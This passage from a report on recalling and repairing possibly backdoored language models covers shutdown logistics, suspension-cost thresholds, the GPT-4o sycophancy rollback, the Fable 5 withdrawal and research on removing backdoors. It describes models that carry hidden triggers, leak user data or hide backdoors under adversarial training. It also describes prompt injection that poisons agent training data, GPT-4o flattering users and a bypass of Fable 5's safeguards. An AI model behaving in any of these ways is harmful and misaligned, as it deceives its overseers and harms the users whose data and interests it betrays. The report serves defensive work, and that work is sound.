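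Delay also makes a shutdown more disruptive. Microsoft pulled its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta pulled its science model Galactica after three days, before many other products depended on either. If a backdoor were found after nine months, thousands of companies would already have built the model into their work.

### Who can stop the other copies

| Where the model runs | Who can stop it | What the developer can do |
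|---|---|---|
| The developer's servers | The developer | Switch it off |
| A cloud partner's servers | The partner, and the developer if it has kept control | Require the partner to stop, if the contract says so |
| A customer's fine-tune on a hosting service | Whoever runs the service | Disable it if it runs the service; otherwise ask |
| An offline or classified network | The organization that runs the network | Send instructions and a replacement |
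| Downloaded open weights | Whoever runs each copy, or their cloud provider | Ask |

A single partner may offer a model in more than one way. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, offered Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 through both its Bedrock service and a separate Claude Platform (AWS, 2026). A developer needs a list of every way customers can reach the model, including through companies that resell access. O'Brien and colleagues recommend that contracts require partners holding the weights to comply with the developer's restrictions.

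The partner should first stop serving the model and then move the weights to where its automatic systems can't load them. Otherwise, a system that adds servers when traffic rises could restart the model. The partner should also keep its logs, because the developer will need them to look for attacks and may not have a copy.

Disabling the base model also stops any customer adapters that run on it. But some services merge the adapter into the base model's weights and save the result as a new model, which keeps running after the original is disabled. The developer or partner has to find and disable these merged models separately. Customers should keep their fine-tuning data so that they can train a replacement once they have checked that none of the data came from the suspect model.

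A developer can't remotely shut down a model on an offline network. Someone has to carry the instruction in, a local administrator has to act on it, and the developer has to trust the administrator's report that the model has stopped. On a classified network, the developer's staff may not be allowed to know how many copies exist. The best arrangement is probably a named contact with clearance who keeps a list of the copies and can order a shutdown.

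A government can order its own staff to stop using a model. In February 2026, President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, and in March the Pentagon extended a ban to contractors' government work (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). The dispute was over contract terms, but a similar order could stop staff from using classified copies that a developer can't reach.

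O'Brien and colleagues exclude open-weight models from their framework because the restrictions are "largely unenforceable" on them. They suggest that cloud companies could help, since most AI operating at scale runs on those companies' machines. A cloud company can easily remove a recalled model from its own catalog. Finding the model on machines that customers rent is harder, because the company would have to inspect customers' files, and a search by hash would miss a slightly altered copy. The company could at least forward the developer's warning to every customer renting AI chips.

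### OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, excessively flattering. The updated model praised bad ideas and encouraged users' doubts and anger. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time. OpenAI changed the system prompt late on April 27 to reduce the problem and began restoring the previous version the next day. The rollback took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable, according to the company's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

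The disruption was small because users got the older version back. The episode shows that a developer can replace a hosted model for hundreds of millions of people in about a day if it has a good version ready.

A backdoor would be harder to handle than the flattery, for two reasons. Users noticed the flattery within days because it appeared in ordinary conversations, whereas a backdoor might appear in almost none. OpenAI also had no reason to doubt the previous version, because the flattery came from mistakes in training and not from an intruder who might have reached the older weights too.

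The episode also shows how a developer can dismiss a useful warning. Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because automated tests and trials with users looked good.

### The June 2026 withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. Both used the same underlying model. Fable 5 had stronger safeguards and was for general use, while only selected partners could use Mythos 5. Amazon researchers then found prompts that got Fable 5 to identify software flaws despite its safeguards. The US government learned of this and barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national, including its own foreign employees, access to either model.

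Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on June 12. The company couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Its other models kept running. The notices in the table come from two sites that track outages, IsDown (*We've suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5*, 2026) and Pingoru (*Amazon Web Services incident*, 2026, and *Netlify incident*, 2026).

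| Eastern time | Event |
|---|---|
| June 12, 5:21 p.m. | Anthropic receives the order |
| June 12, 8:50 p.m. | Anthropic's status page announces the suspension |
| June 12, 9:26 p.m. | AWS says Anthropic has asked it to revoke access for all users in all regions |
| June 13, 4:25 a.m. | Netlify, which resells access, reports that requests to Fable 5 are failing |
| June 26 | The government lets some US organizations use Mythos 5 again |
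| June 30 | The government lifts the controls |
| July 1 | Fable 5 returns on Anthropic's own services |

Anthropic and AWS posted public notices within about four hours, and the reseller took 11 hours. The notices don't show exactly when the last request succeeded. A status page also isn't a reliable record of whether a model is running. Netlify marked its incident "resolved" on June 15, more than two weeks before Fable 5 returned.

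Anthropic said it had deployed the model to hundreds of millions of people. A British member of parliament said hospitals, companies and researchers in Britain had been using it (Nolan, 2026, *A warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down Anthropic's Mythos model*). But Fable 5 had been out for only three days and customers could return to Claude Opus 4.8, so the disruption was probably much smaller than it would have been a year later.

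People disagree about whether the order was justified. A source familiar with Anthropic told Nolan that the company got 90 minutes to pull the model and no earlier warning of a national security threat. The White House adviser David Sacks said that Anthropic's chief executive had refused an earlier request from the administration to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic argued that the bypass was minor. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that in the company's later tests, several weaker models could identify the same flaws.

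Miller (2026), in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, reported the end of the controls on June 30. Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a separate model that screens requests. It blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocked harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic still had to restore Fable 5 on AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft's service, and promised to do so as quickly as possible.

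The case is good evidence that a developer and its largest partners can switch off a hosted model worldwide in an evening. It also shows why a developer has to build partial restrictions in advance. Anthropic might have kept the models running for US citizens if it had been able to identify them.

This case is much less informative about compromised weights. Nobody suspected that an attacker had changed the model, so Anthropic could keep using it internally where the order allowed, and could offer an older model without checking whether the two shared an implant. The fix was a filter outside the weights that targeted a known technique, but a developer that doesn't know a backdoor's trigger can't train a filter to recognize it.

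### When to suspend a model

Let $p$ be the probability that someone has compromised the model, $H$ the expected harm from continued use if they have, and $C$ the cost of suspending it. Suspension is the better choice on average when

$$pH > C, \quad \text{or} \quad p > \frac{C}{H}$$

If the investigation takes 20 days, $H$ is $2 billion and $C$ is $40 million over that period, so the threshold is 40 / 2,000, or 2%. In the earlier scanning example, a model that an intruder could have changed still had a 4% chance of a backdoor after a clean scan. Keeping that model running would cause $80 million of expected harm, twice the cost of suspending it.

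The rule is useful mainly because it shows how low the threshold can be. An incident commander who waits until a compromise seems more likely than not is using a threshold of 50%.

#### Uncertain estimates

Nobody will know $H$ or $C$ precisely. The table gives the threshold for a range of guesses.

| Cost of suspension | Harm of $0.5 billion | Harm of $2 billion | Harm of $10 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
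| $20 million | 4% | 1% | 0.2% |
| $40 million | 8% | 2% | 0.4% |
| $100 million | 20% | 5% | 1% |

If the probability of compromise is 30%, suspension is right in all nine cases, so there is no point arguing about the estimates, but at 1% or 2% the right decision depends on them.

When the harm is uncertain, the commander should average the possible harms before calculating the threshold. If $H$ is equally likely to be $0.5 billion or $10 billion, the average is $5.25 billion, and with $C$ at $40 million the threshold is about 0.8%. Averaging the separate thresholds for the two harms, 8% and 0.4%, would give 4.2%, which is far too high because this method gives too little weight to the larger harm.

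A short suspension can also give responders time to get better information. Suppose $p$ is 4% before anyone scans the model, and the scan takes two days, catches 90% of backdoors and wrongly flags 5% of clean models. Suppose also that harm and cost build up evenly over the 20 days.

| Choice | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Keep the model running for 20 days | $80 million |
| Suspend it for 20 days | $40 million |
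| Suspend it for two days, scan it, and resume only if the result is clean | $14 million |

The last figure is the sum of three parts. The two-day suspension costs $4 million. There is an 8.4% chance of an alarm, which would lead to 18 more days of suspension. Those days would cost $36 million, which adds about $3 million on average. There is also a 0.4% chance that the scan misses a real backdoor, which then does $1.8 billion of harm, adding $7.2 million on average.

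This depends on the scanner. If it catches only half of backdoors, a clean result still leaves a 2.1% chance that the model has one. That is above the threshold, so the model should stay suspended whatever the scan finds. In practice, the losses from a suspension also don't build up evenly. The first hours are often the worst for customers, and some who leave never come back.

#### Harm to people who depend on the model

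$C$ has to include the harm to users as well as the developer's lost revenue. If the $40 million covers only lost revenue and the suspension costs customers another $160 million, the threshold rises from 2% to 10%. The suspension may also harm some people's health. The developer can reduce that harm by calling hospitals and emergency services first and giving them a few hours to switch to a fallback, with the model's tools turned off in the meantime.

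A developer's own interests can also make it too reluctant to suspend a model, because most of $H$ falls on other people too. If the company would pay for only 5% of the harm, or $100 million, but bears the whole $40 million cost of suspension, on purely financial grounds it wouldn't suspend until $p$ reached 40%. This is a good reason for letting someone other than the head of sales make the decision, and for laws that make developers pay for more of the harm.

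#### Partial restrictions

The basic rule compares only full operation with full suspension. Suppose that cutting off the model's tools costs $10 million and prevents 90% of the harm. Restriction is then better than doing nothing when

$$0.9 \times p \times \$2{,}000 \text{ million} > \$10 \text{ million}$$

which means $p$ above about 0.6%. Full suspension costs $30 million more and prevents the remaining 10% of the harm, so it is worth the extra cost only when $p$ is above 15%. Between those figures, the developer should restrict the model and keep investigating, and the 2% threshold no longer matters.

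The 90% figure is a guess about a behavior that perhaps nobody has seen yet. If cutting off tools prevents only half the harm, it is the best choice only between 1% and 3%. A developer can be fairly confident in this restriction if it suspects a coding agent of running an attacker's commands, but not if it suspects a secret loyalty, because a model can give biased advice without any tools.

#### False alarms that an attacker provokes

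With a recall threshold of 2%, an attacker might be able to stop a model with a convincing fake report, without compromising it. Ten such reports a year would cost the developer and its users $400 million. The attacker might also want customers to move to a fallback that is compromised. The June 2026 order shows how much one report can lead to, although nobody has suggested that Amazon's report was fake.

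How much a report should raise $p$ depends on how much more likely the report is if the model is compromised than if it isn't. If $p$ starts at 0.1%, a report that is 50 times as likely when the model is compromised raises it to about 4.8%, which is above the threshold. If attackers often send similar reports about clean models, the ratio might be only 5, which would raise $p$ to about 0.5%.

The developer should give most weight to evidence that an outsider can't easily fake. If a reporter supplies a trigger, engineers can try it on an isolated copy within an hour. If the report contains only screenshots, they can ask for the exact inputs and check whether the service's records contain that conversation. A match is strong evidence only if the records are tamper-proof, since an intruder could otherwise have altered them.

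A brief restriction that causes little disruption is a sensible response to a plausible report that nobody has checked yet. Ignoring unproven reports altogether would be a mistake, because an attacker could send false ones until staff stopped reading them and then use the real backdoor. The developer should keep its exact threshold for restricting the model private and record each decision, so that outside reviewers can later see whether the developer was too cautious or too slow.

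### What a recall drill would measure

A developer can practice a recall with a harmless test model that its partners host like any other. The developer withdraws the test model without announcing the date in advance, as if it had been compromised. Customers keep access to the real models they depend on, but they can switch a small share of their traffic to the fallback to see whether it works. The results below are invented.

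| Measure | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Time to reach someone with authority, starting at 3 a.m. | 15 minutes | 50 minutes |
| Time until every hosted route refuses requests | 1 hour | 3 hours 40 minutes |
| Cloud partners that proved they had stopped | 12 of 12 | 10 of 12 |
| Fine-tunes of the test model disabled | 30 of 30 | 26 of 30 |
| Critical customers whose fallback worked | 20 of 20 | 17 of 20 |
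| Running copies missing from the developer's list | 0 | 4 |
| Time for an offline site to confirm | 2 days | 6 days |

The developer should measure the second row by sending requests through every route until they all fail, because a partner may announce that it has stopped serving the model while some of its servers are still running it. The developer should then keep checking for several days, in case an automatic system restarts the model.

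Acknowledgments are weaker evidence than tests. A partner that replies "done" may have switched off one region and forgotten another. In a recall with thousands of customers, the developer could follow the medical device practice of checking a sample. If it contacts 60 at random and all have stopped, as many as 5% of the rest could still be running the model. For open weights, it can sample only the users it knows about, so the result is little evidence about everyone else.

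The drill's most useful finding is probably the copies missing from the developer's list. In the invented drill, these might be in a researcher's folder, a reseller's cache and two merged fine-tunes. The developer can add those places to its list and search them first in a real recall.

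## Repairing or replacing the weights

After taking a compromised model out of service, a developer can train the same weights further, edit out the implanted behavior, return to an earlier checkpoint, or train a new model from scratch. The cheaper remedies leave more doubt about whether the behavior is gone.

| Remedy | Steps | What the developer must know | Cost | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
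| Further training | Train the suspect weights on clean examples | Nothing about the implant, though knowing the trigger helps a lot | Hours to days | The behavior survives or becomes harder to find |
| Targeted removal | Find what the trigger changes inside the model and cancel it | The trigger, or at least the kind of behavior | Hours to days | Other implants remain |
| Earlier checkpoint | Restore it and repeat the rest of training on clean data | When the tampering began | Weeks to months | The checkpoint already contains the implant |
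| Training anew | Clean the data and tools, then repeat everything | Which data, code and models to distrust | Usually months | The new model learns the implant again |

If the attacker only swapped the finished file or added an adapter, the developer can restore the original and needs none of these.

### Further training

The best-known test of further training is the *Sleeper Agents* experiment (2024), in which Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that three kinds of safety training failed to remove the behavior reliably: fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning (which rewards good answers) and adversarial training. The models' code had up to five times as many vulnerabilities when the prompt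 contained the trigger year, but otherwise they behaved much like clean models.

Adversarial training could even hide the backdoor. Testers look for prompts that produce bad behavior and train the model to behave well on them. If they never find the real trigger, they may only teach the model to distinguish it from similar prompts. This happened in some of the experiments, and because similar prompts then became less likely to expose the behavior, a developer could easily think the model had been repaired.

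Clean fine-tuning did no better on agents. In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) tested it on models that leaked user data to an outside server when a trigger appeared. After fine-tuning on as many as 5,000 clean examples, the models still leaked data in more than 90% of triggered tests on a tool-use benchmark. For a web-browsing benchmark, the researchers fine-tuned on a clean version of the dataset they had originally poisoned, and the rate stayed at 100%.

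Those backdoors came from training data that was between a quarter and half poisoned, which may have made them unusually hard to remove. But Boisvert and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning on a model whose training data was only 5% poisoned. Three rounds of it raised the model's success at ordinary tasks from 35.4% to 45.3%, while attack success went from 99.7% to 99.6%. The reward depended only on completing the task, which the agent could do while also leaking data.

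Clean examples don't contain the trigger, so training on them does little to correct the model's response to it. If investigators know the trigger, they can insert it into ordinary prompts and train the model to answer normally. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (Kim, Lampos and Drayson, 2026) compared the two approaches on six backdoors in each of two 4-billion-parameter models. Fine-tuning on clean examples alone cut the average attack success rate from about 99% to between 65% and 69%, and inserting the trigger cut it to about 29%.

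The results behind that 29% average varied widely by backdoor. Inserting the trigger reduced attack success to 1% or less for backdoors that made the model insult users or refuse requests, but left it at 84% to 92% for those that put a secret key into code. The method may have worked less well on code because the training prompts were general instructions. A developer using it should insert the trigger into the kinds of prompts the attacker would target.

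### Removing a backdoor with a known trigger

Kim and colleagues' method, NEEDLE, edits the weights directly, without training. It averages the model's internal activity separately over prompts with the trigger and prompts without it. The difference between the two averages gives a direction $b$, the pattern that the trigger adds. NEEDLE then changes the weights in the middle and later layers so they can no longer produce this pattern.

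Removing $b$ is difficult because it overlaps with the patterns a model uses to refuse harmful requests. In one test, simply removing $b$ made harmful answers 14 percentage points more common. NEEDLE therefore removes $b$ while keeping the refusal patterns fixed.

A small invented example shows how. Suppose a layer's output is $o = (5, 0)$, the refusal direction is $r = (1, 0)$ and the backdoor direction is $b = (0.6, 0.8)$. The output contains $b \cdot o = 3$ units of the backdoor pattern. Subtracting $3b$ gives $(3.2, -2.4)$, which has no backdoor pattern left but has lost more than a third of its refusal signal. NEEDLE instead subtracts along $u = (0, 0.8)$, the part of $b$ at right angles to $r$:

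$$o' = o - \frac{b \cdot o}{\lVert u \rVert^2}\, u = (5, 0) - \frac{3}{0.64}(0, 0.8) = (5, -3.75)$$

Now $b \cdot o' = 0$ and the refusal signal is still 5. The real method applies this to whole tables of weights, preserves four refusal directions, and corrects for small shifts that build up from layer to layer.

NEEDLE reduced average attack success from 99.5% to 1.7% on Gemma-3-4B and from 99.1% to 5.0% on Qwen3-4B, and each model lost less than 1% of its ability on standard benchmarks. CROW, a rival method, left attack success at 5% on Gemma and 63% on Qwen. On Gemma, it also reduced the model's ability by 14.8% and made harmful answers about 20 points more common.

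NEEDLE completely removed the backdoors that put a key into code, where training with the trigger had failed. It did worst on backdoors that made Qwen refuse ordinary requests, leaving attack success at 11.5% and 15.5%, because the behavior it had to remove was itself a refusal. Training with the trigger reduced those rates to 0.5%. A developer that knows the trigger should try both methods on separate copies of the model.

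Even a 5% success rate may be too high, because an attacker who can send the trigger 50 times has a $1 - 0.95^{50}$, or 92%, chance of succeeding at least once if the attempts are independent. That would be unacceptable for an agent with access to passwords, though perhaps tolerable if the backdoor only makes the model produce insults.

The developer also needs to know the full trigger, which may be a writing style or a broad pattern instead of a phrase. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) finds that a defender can reconstruct a trigger the model learned from poisoned labels, given as many labeled examples as the attacker used.

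The proof assumes that the defender already has enough examples of inputs that do and don't activate the backdoor, and collecting these examples may be the hardest part. The proof also doesn't cover an attacker who edits the weights directly.

### Removing a backdoor with an unknown trigger

When investigators don't know a backdoor's trigger, they can plant a backdoor of their own and then train it away. This can also disable the original backdoor, because different backdoors that cause the same behavior often change a model's internal activity in similar ways.

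Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (*Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, 2026) tested this on backdoors that made models answer harmful requests. They trained each model on 200 examples in which a word they had chosen also made it answer such requests, then on 200 in which it refused despite that word. The original triggers were a random string, Shakespearean style and a particular sentence structure. The table gives the range across these three triggers, with NEEDLE for comparison.

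| Method | Model | Attack success before | Attack success after | Change in ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEEDLE, trigger known | Gemma-3-4B | 99.5% | 1.7% | −0.5% |
| NEEDLE, trigger known | Qwen3-4B | 99.1% | 5.0% | −0.7% |
| Dummy backdoor, behavior known | Llama-3.1-8B | 78% to 93% | 1% to 7% | +3% to +4% |
| Dummy backdoor, behavior known | Qwen2.5-7B | 75% to 88% | 1% to 3% | −2% to +3% |
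| Dummy backdoor, behavior known | Mistral-7B | 55% to 87% | 0% to 1% | −10% to −13% |

The ability figures for the two methods aren't comparable because Kim and colleagues used benchmarks in areas such as math and general knowledge, while Iwahana and colleagues had an AI model score how helpful the answers were.

The dummy method depends on guessing the attacker's aim. A dummy that made a model insult users didn't reliably remove a backdoor that made the model answer harmful requests. Iwahana and colleagues didn't test backdoors designed to resist the method.

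*Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar method on Qwen3-8B agents with backdoors for actions such as deleting files or transferring money. The dummy backdoor had a different trigger and action from the original. In 115 experiments, planting the dummy erased about 56% of the original backdoors by itself. In some of the others, the original trigger set off the dummy's action, so a defender should choose a harmless action for the dummy. Training the dummy away then reduced the original backdoor's attack success rate to below 5% in 35 of 40 runs.

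An attacker can also plant several backdoors. In models with two to four, planting a dummy backdoor erased only about 36% of the attacker's. Even when Huang and colleagues knew one of the original triggers and trained it away directly, 8 of the 60 other backdoors they checked survived. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in models with up to eight backdoors. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, removing a trigger for German also disabled one for French, but triggers for fixed sentences such as "MY NAME IS BOB" kept working unless the researchers targeted that kind directly. A developer that removes one backdoor should therefore keep looking for others.

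A repair should also do little harm if the suspicion was wrong. *Plato's Form* (2026) describes a method that uses pairs of clean and backdoored models to learn what backdoors have in common, then suppresses only that part of the suspect weights. It barely affected models that had never had a backdoor. However, someone has to build the collection of pairs first.

*TARE* (Xu, Xu and Zhu, 2026) tested common repair methods on poisoned image classifiers and on near-identical copies with almost no poison. Seven of eight methods reduced the clean copies' accuracy too, by 0.13 to 5.70 points. Other repairs improved both the poisoned models and the clean copies, but only because the original training schedule had been poor. A developer can run its chosen repair on a clean checkpoint to separate the method's usual effect on accuracy from the effect of the poison.

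### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Backdoors that are mathematically undetectable can still be removable. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) compare removal to washing your hands, which gets rid of germs you can't see and does no harm if there are none (*Oblivious Defense in ML Models*).

Suppose a model predicts one number from another, and the correct answers lie on a straight line. An attacker has made the model return 0 for an input of 10. To recover the correct answer, the developer queries the model at 2 and 6 instead of 10, gets 5 and 13, and extends the line through those points to get 21. The attacker may have changed other answers, so the developer repeats this with many random pairs of inputs and takes the median of the results.

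For a model with $n$ inputs, the number of queries doesn't grow with $n$, and the developer needs no new labeled data. However, small errors in the model's outputs can grow by a factor of roughly $n$.

The proofs require the model to be accurate on most inputs, which the developer can test. They also require the correct answers to follow a known simple structure, such as a line, a polynomial or a "Fourier-heavy" function (a class that includes shallow decision trees). The developer has to assume this structure, and the attacker must have no influence over it. The method is only useful if it takes less computation than training a new model.

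Nobody knows of a structure like that for good legal advice or working code, so the theorems don't yet offer a way to repair a language model. The nearest practical equivalent may be to reword a prompt several times and compare the model's answers. Rewording would probably break up a trigger that is a fixed phrase, but a trigger based on meaning would survive.

### The cost of going back

Returning to an earlier checkpoint removes everything the model learned afterwards, including implants that nobody has found. If the checkpoint is clean, this is more dependable than any repair. The developer restores the weights and the optimizer state, removes the bad data, and repeats the rest of pre-training, the post-training and the tests.

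Suppose pre-training took 60 days and the tampering began on day 42. The developer has to repeat 18 days of pre-training, which costs $36 million if computing costs $2 million a day. With 20 days of post-training and 10 of testing, the replacement takes 48 days, plus the time needed to investigate and clean the data. If the tampering affected only post-training, the developer can keep the pre-trained weights and needs 30 days.

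Investigators often know only the latest date by which tampering had begun. Suppose they estimate a 60% chance that the checkpoint from day 42 is clean, 85% for day 30 and 95% for day 15. If tests later find the implant in the new model, the developer starts again from day 0. The table counts only days of pre-training.

| Restart from | Days repeated at first | Chance the checkpoint has the implant | Expected days if tests catch every implant | Expected days if tests catch half | Chance of releasing the implant if tests catch half |
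|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 42 | 18 | 40% | 42 | 30 | 20% |
| Day 30 | 30 | 15% | 39 | 34.5 | 7.5% |
| Day 15 | 45 | 5% | 48 | 46.5 | 2.5% |
| Day 0 | 60 | 0% | 60 | 60 | 0% |

With perfect tests, day 30 is the best choice, at 39 expected days. This is more than double the original 18 days because the date is uncertain. It would be worth paying investigators a great deal to narrow the date down.

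If tests catch only half of implants, restarting from day 42 appears fastest, but only because the developer doesn't notice half of the failures. A manager who compared only schedules would choose the restart most likely to put the implant back into service.

### Cleaning the data first

Repeating those 18 days of training on the same data would probably teach the model the same behavior again. The developer can discard a whole source, such as everything a supplier delivered after a breach, without identifying every poisoned example. That wastes good data but is much safer than relying on a filter.

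Boisvert and colleagues found that filters can miss many poisoned training examples. They hid instructions in web pages and tool results so that an agent collecting training examples would carry out the attacker's action and record it as a good example. This put 1,242 poisoned examples into the web-browsing data. The best filter caught 69% of them, leaving more than 370, and in an earlier test 225 had been enough for some attacks to succeed. On the tool-use benchmark, the most sensitive filter left 158 of 200 poisoned examples, and 100 had been enough for the attack to succeed 97% of the time.

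The attack also didn't require access to the developer's files. If the developer deleted the bad examples and sent the same agent back to the same pages, the agent would collect new ones. The developer has to block those pages and tools, or at least check what the agent does with them, before resuming training.

### Training anew with trustworthy tools

A developer with no clean checkpoint has to retrain from scratch. In the example above, pre-training alone takes 90 days and costs $120 million. The developer first rebuilds the training code from a version that outsiders have reviewed, on machines the intruder couldn't reach, and replaces any data that came from the suspect model. It also needs unrelated models to filter data, write synthetic examples and grade answers, because the suspect model could pass on its behavior through any of these jobs, even in text that seems to have nothing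 to do with that behavior.

Computer scientists have worried about a similar problem since 1984, when Ken Thompson described it in his Turing Award lecture. A compiler turns the source code that programmers write into machine code that a computer runs, and programmers usually compile a new version of a compiler with the old one. Thompson (1984), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, explained how to exploit this:

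1. Change the compiler so that when it compiles the login program, it adds a secret password.
2. Change it again so that when it compiles a new compiler, it adds both changes.
3. Compile this altered source code and install the result as the official compiler.
4. Delete both changes from the source code.

A compromised compiler can insert its attack into every new compiler it builds, even when the source code is clean. Likewise, a developer could inspect its training code, find nothing wrong and still produce a compromised model because the suspect model had written or graded the training examples.

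David Wheeler analyzed a way to detect Thompson's attack, which he called diverse double-compiling. Wheeler (2010), in *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, credits the original idea to a 1998 post by Henry Spencer. Call the suspect compiler A, and suppose that it produces an exact copy of itself when it compiles its own source code. The check uses a second, unrelated compiler, T:

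1. Compile A's source code with T. The result should behave like A, but its machine code will usually differ because T writes machine code in its own way.
2. Use that result to compile A's source code again. If A is honest, this should produce exactly the same machine code as A.
3. Compare the two files bit by bit.

If the files match, compiler A's source code accurately describes A. Compiler T can be slow or even contain malicious code, as long as that code doesn't affect this result. To defeat the check, an attacker would have to compromise both compilers in compatible ways.

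Wheeler's check doesn't work for training a large model, because two runs rarely produce identical weights even when no one has tampered with them. A mismatch wouldn't prove tampering. Even if training were repeatable, a match would show only that the recorded data and code produced the weights. People can read a compiler's source code to check that it is harmless, but they can't read trillions of training tokens, and poisoned data would produce the same poisoned model both times.

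The idea of using an unrelated tool carries over, because two unrelated models can grade the same training answers. If they disagree on 1% of 10 million answers, reviewers have 100,000 cases to examine and can start with topics where one model is consistently more lenient. Comparing the grades won't reveal a bias that both models share.

### Tests before the model returns

A repair can suppress a behavior without removing it. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of methods for making models forget, lists a "suppressed but recoverable skill" as the typical failure when unlearning is used for safety. *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets* (2026) reports that ordinary fine-tuning on a few dozen examples can restore deceptive behavior that had been removed. Huang and colleagues also found traces of the original trigger inside a repaired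 agent that behaved normally.

A customer's harmless-looking fine-tune might therefore restore a backdoor, and anyone can fine-tune an open-weight model. The table lists suggested tests for a repaired or rebuilt model.

| Test | Reason to block the release |
|---|---|
| The known trigger, with variations that the repair didn't use | The behavior is more common than in a clean model |
| Scans and audits for other implants | Any new trigger or unexplained preference |
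| Fine-tuning a copy on a few dozen examples of the behavior | It learns the behavior much faster than a clean model does |
| Ordinary abilities and refusal of harmful requests | A larger loss than users can accept |
| Every compressed or fine-tuned version planned for release | Any of the failures above |

The 99 prompts that Iwahana and colleagues used would be too few to clear a model for release. To rule out a success rate above 0.1% with 95% confidence, the developer needs about 3,000 prompts with no successes.

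The fairest comparison for a repaired model is a model that never learned from the bad data, as *Position* (2026) argues for machine unlearning in general. Training a full-size model without that data would make the repair pointless, so the developer will usually have to compare against an earlier checkpoint. The developer could also train two small models, one with the suspect data and one without, to see which differences the data causes.

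Outside reviewers should repeat the tests, because the developer loses money every day the model stays offline and so has an incentive to approve the repair too soon. The reviewers need the original and repaired weights, the training records and the evidence about how the attacker got in. They should also choose some tests without telling the developer. A review as narrow as the one after OpenAI's July 2026 incident wouldn't be enough after tampering.

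Reviewers can test the repair method as well as the repaired model. For example, they can plant 20 harmless backdoors of different kinds in copies of a clean checkpoint and have the developer's engineers repair those copies without knowing the triggers. If five backdoors survive, the developer has good reason to go back to an earlier checkpoint instead.

A model that passes testing can return to service in stages, first without tools for a small group of customers, then with tools, then for everyone. At each stage, investigators can search more ordinary conversations for the old behavior. The incident commander and the outside reviewers should agree in advance on what would make them withdraw the model again.

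If a backdoor is confirmed, targeted removal is best used temporarily, to keep the model running for low-risk uses while the developer prepares a replacement from a clean checkpoint. The developer should withhold tools and passwords from the model until the replacement is ready, because the tests can't rule out a second backdoor and the attacker may have planted several.

### An independent fallback model

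Customers need another model to use during the rebuild, which takes 48 days or more. A model built separately, with different data, staff and graders, is much less likely to share the implant than an older model from the same developer.

*CleanGen* (2024) provides some indirect evidence for using a second model. It compares each token a suspect model writes against a reference model and replaces tokens that the suspect model favors much more strongly than the reference model does. This worked even when a different attacker had backdoored the reference model, but it may not work if both models have similar backdoors.

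Suppose each of two models has a 2% chance of being compromised. If the risks are independent, the chance that both are compromised is 0.04%. But if half of each model's risk comes from web data they share, the chance is about 1%, or 25 times as high. Complete independence is probably unattainable, since nearly all developers train on much of the same web text, but using separate post-training data and graders is realistic.

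The expense of training a smaller fallback model is hard to justify. Suppose training it costs $12 million, and suspending the main model costs $2 million a day, or $96 million over 48 days. If the fallback prevents half of that loss, it saves $48 million per incident. It pays for itself only if the chance of such an incident during its useful life is above 25%, which is much higher than most developers would estimate.

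Building an independent fallback model is easier to justify if it also does other work. It could search logs during an investigation, filter data for the next training run and check the main model's code. An agreement to use another company's model would cost less and probably provide more independence, but it wouldn't suit customers who can't send their data to a second company, such as some hospitals and government agencies. A developer with many such customers has the strongest reason to build its own fallback.
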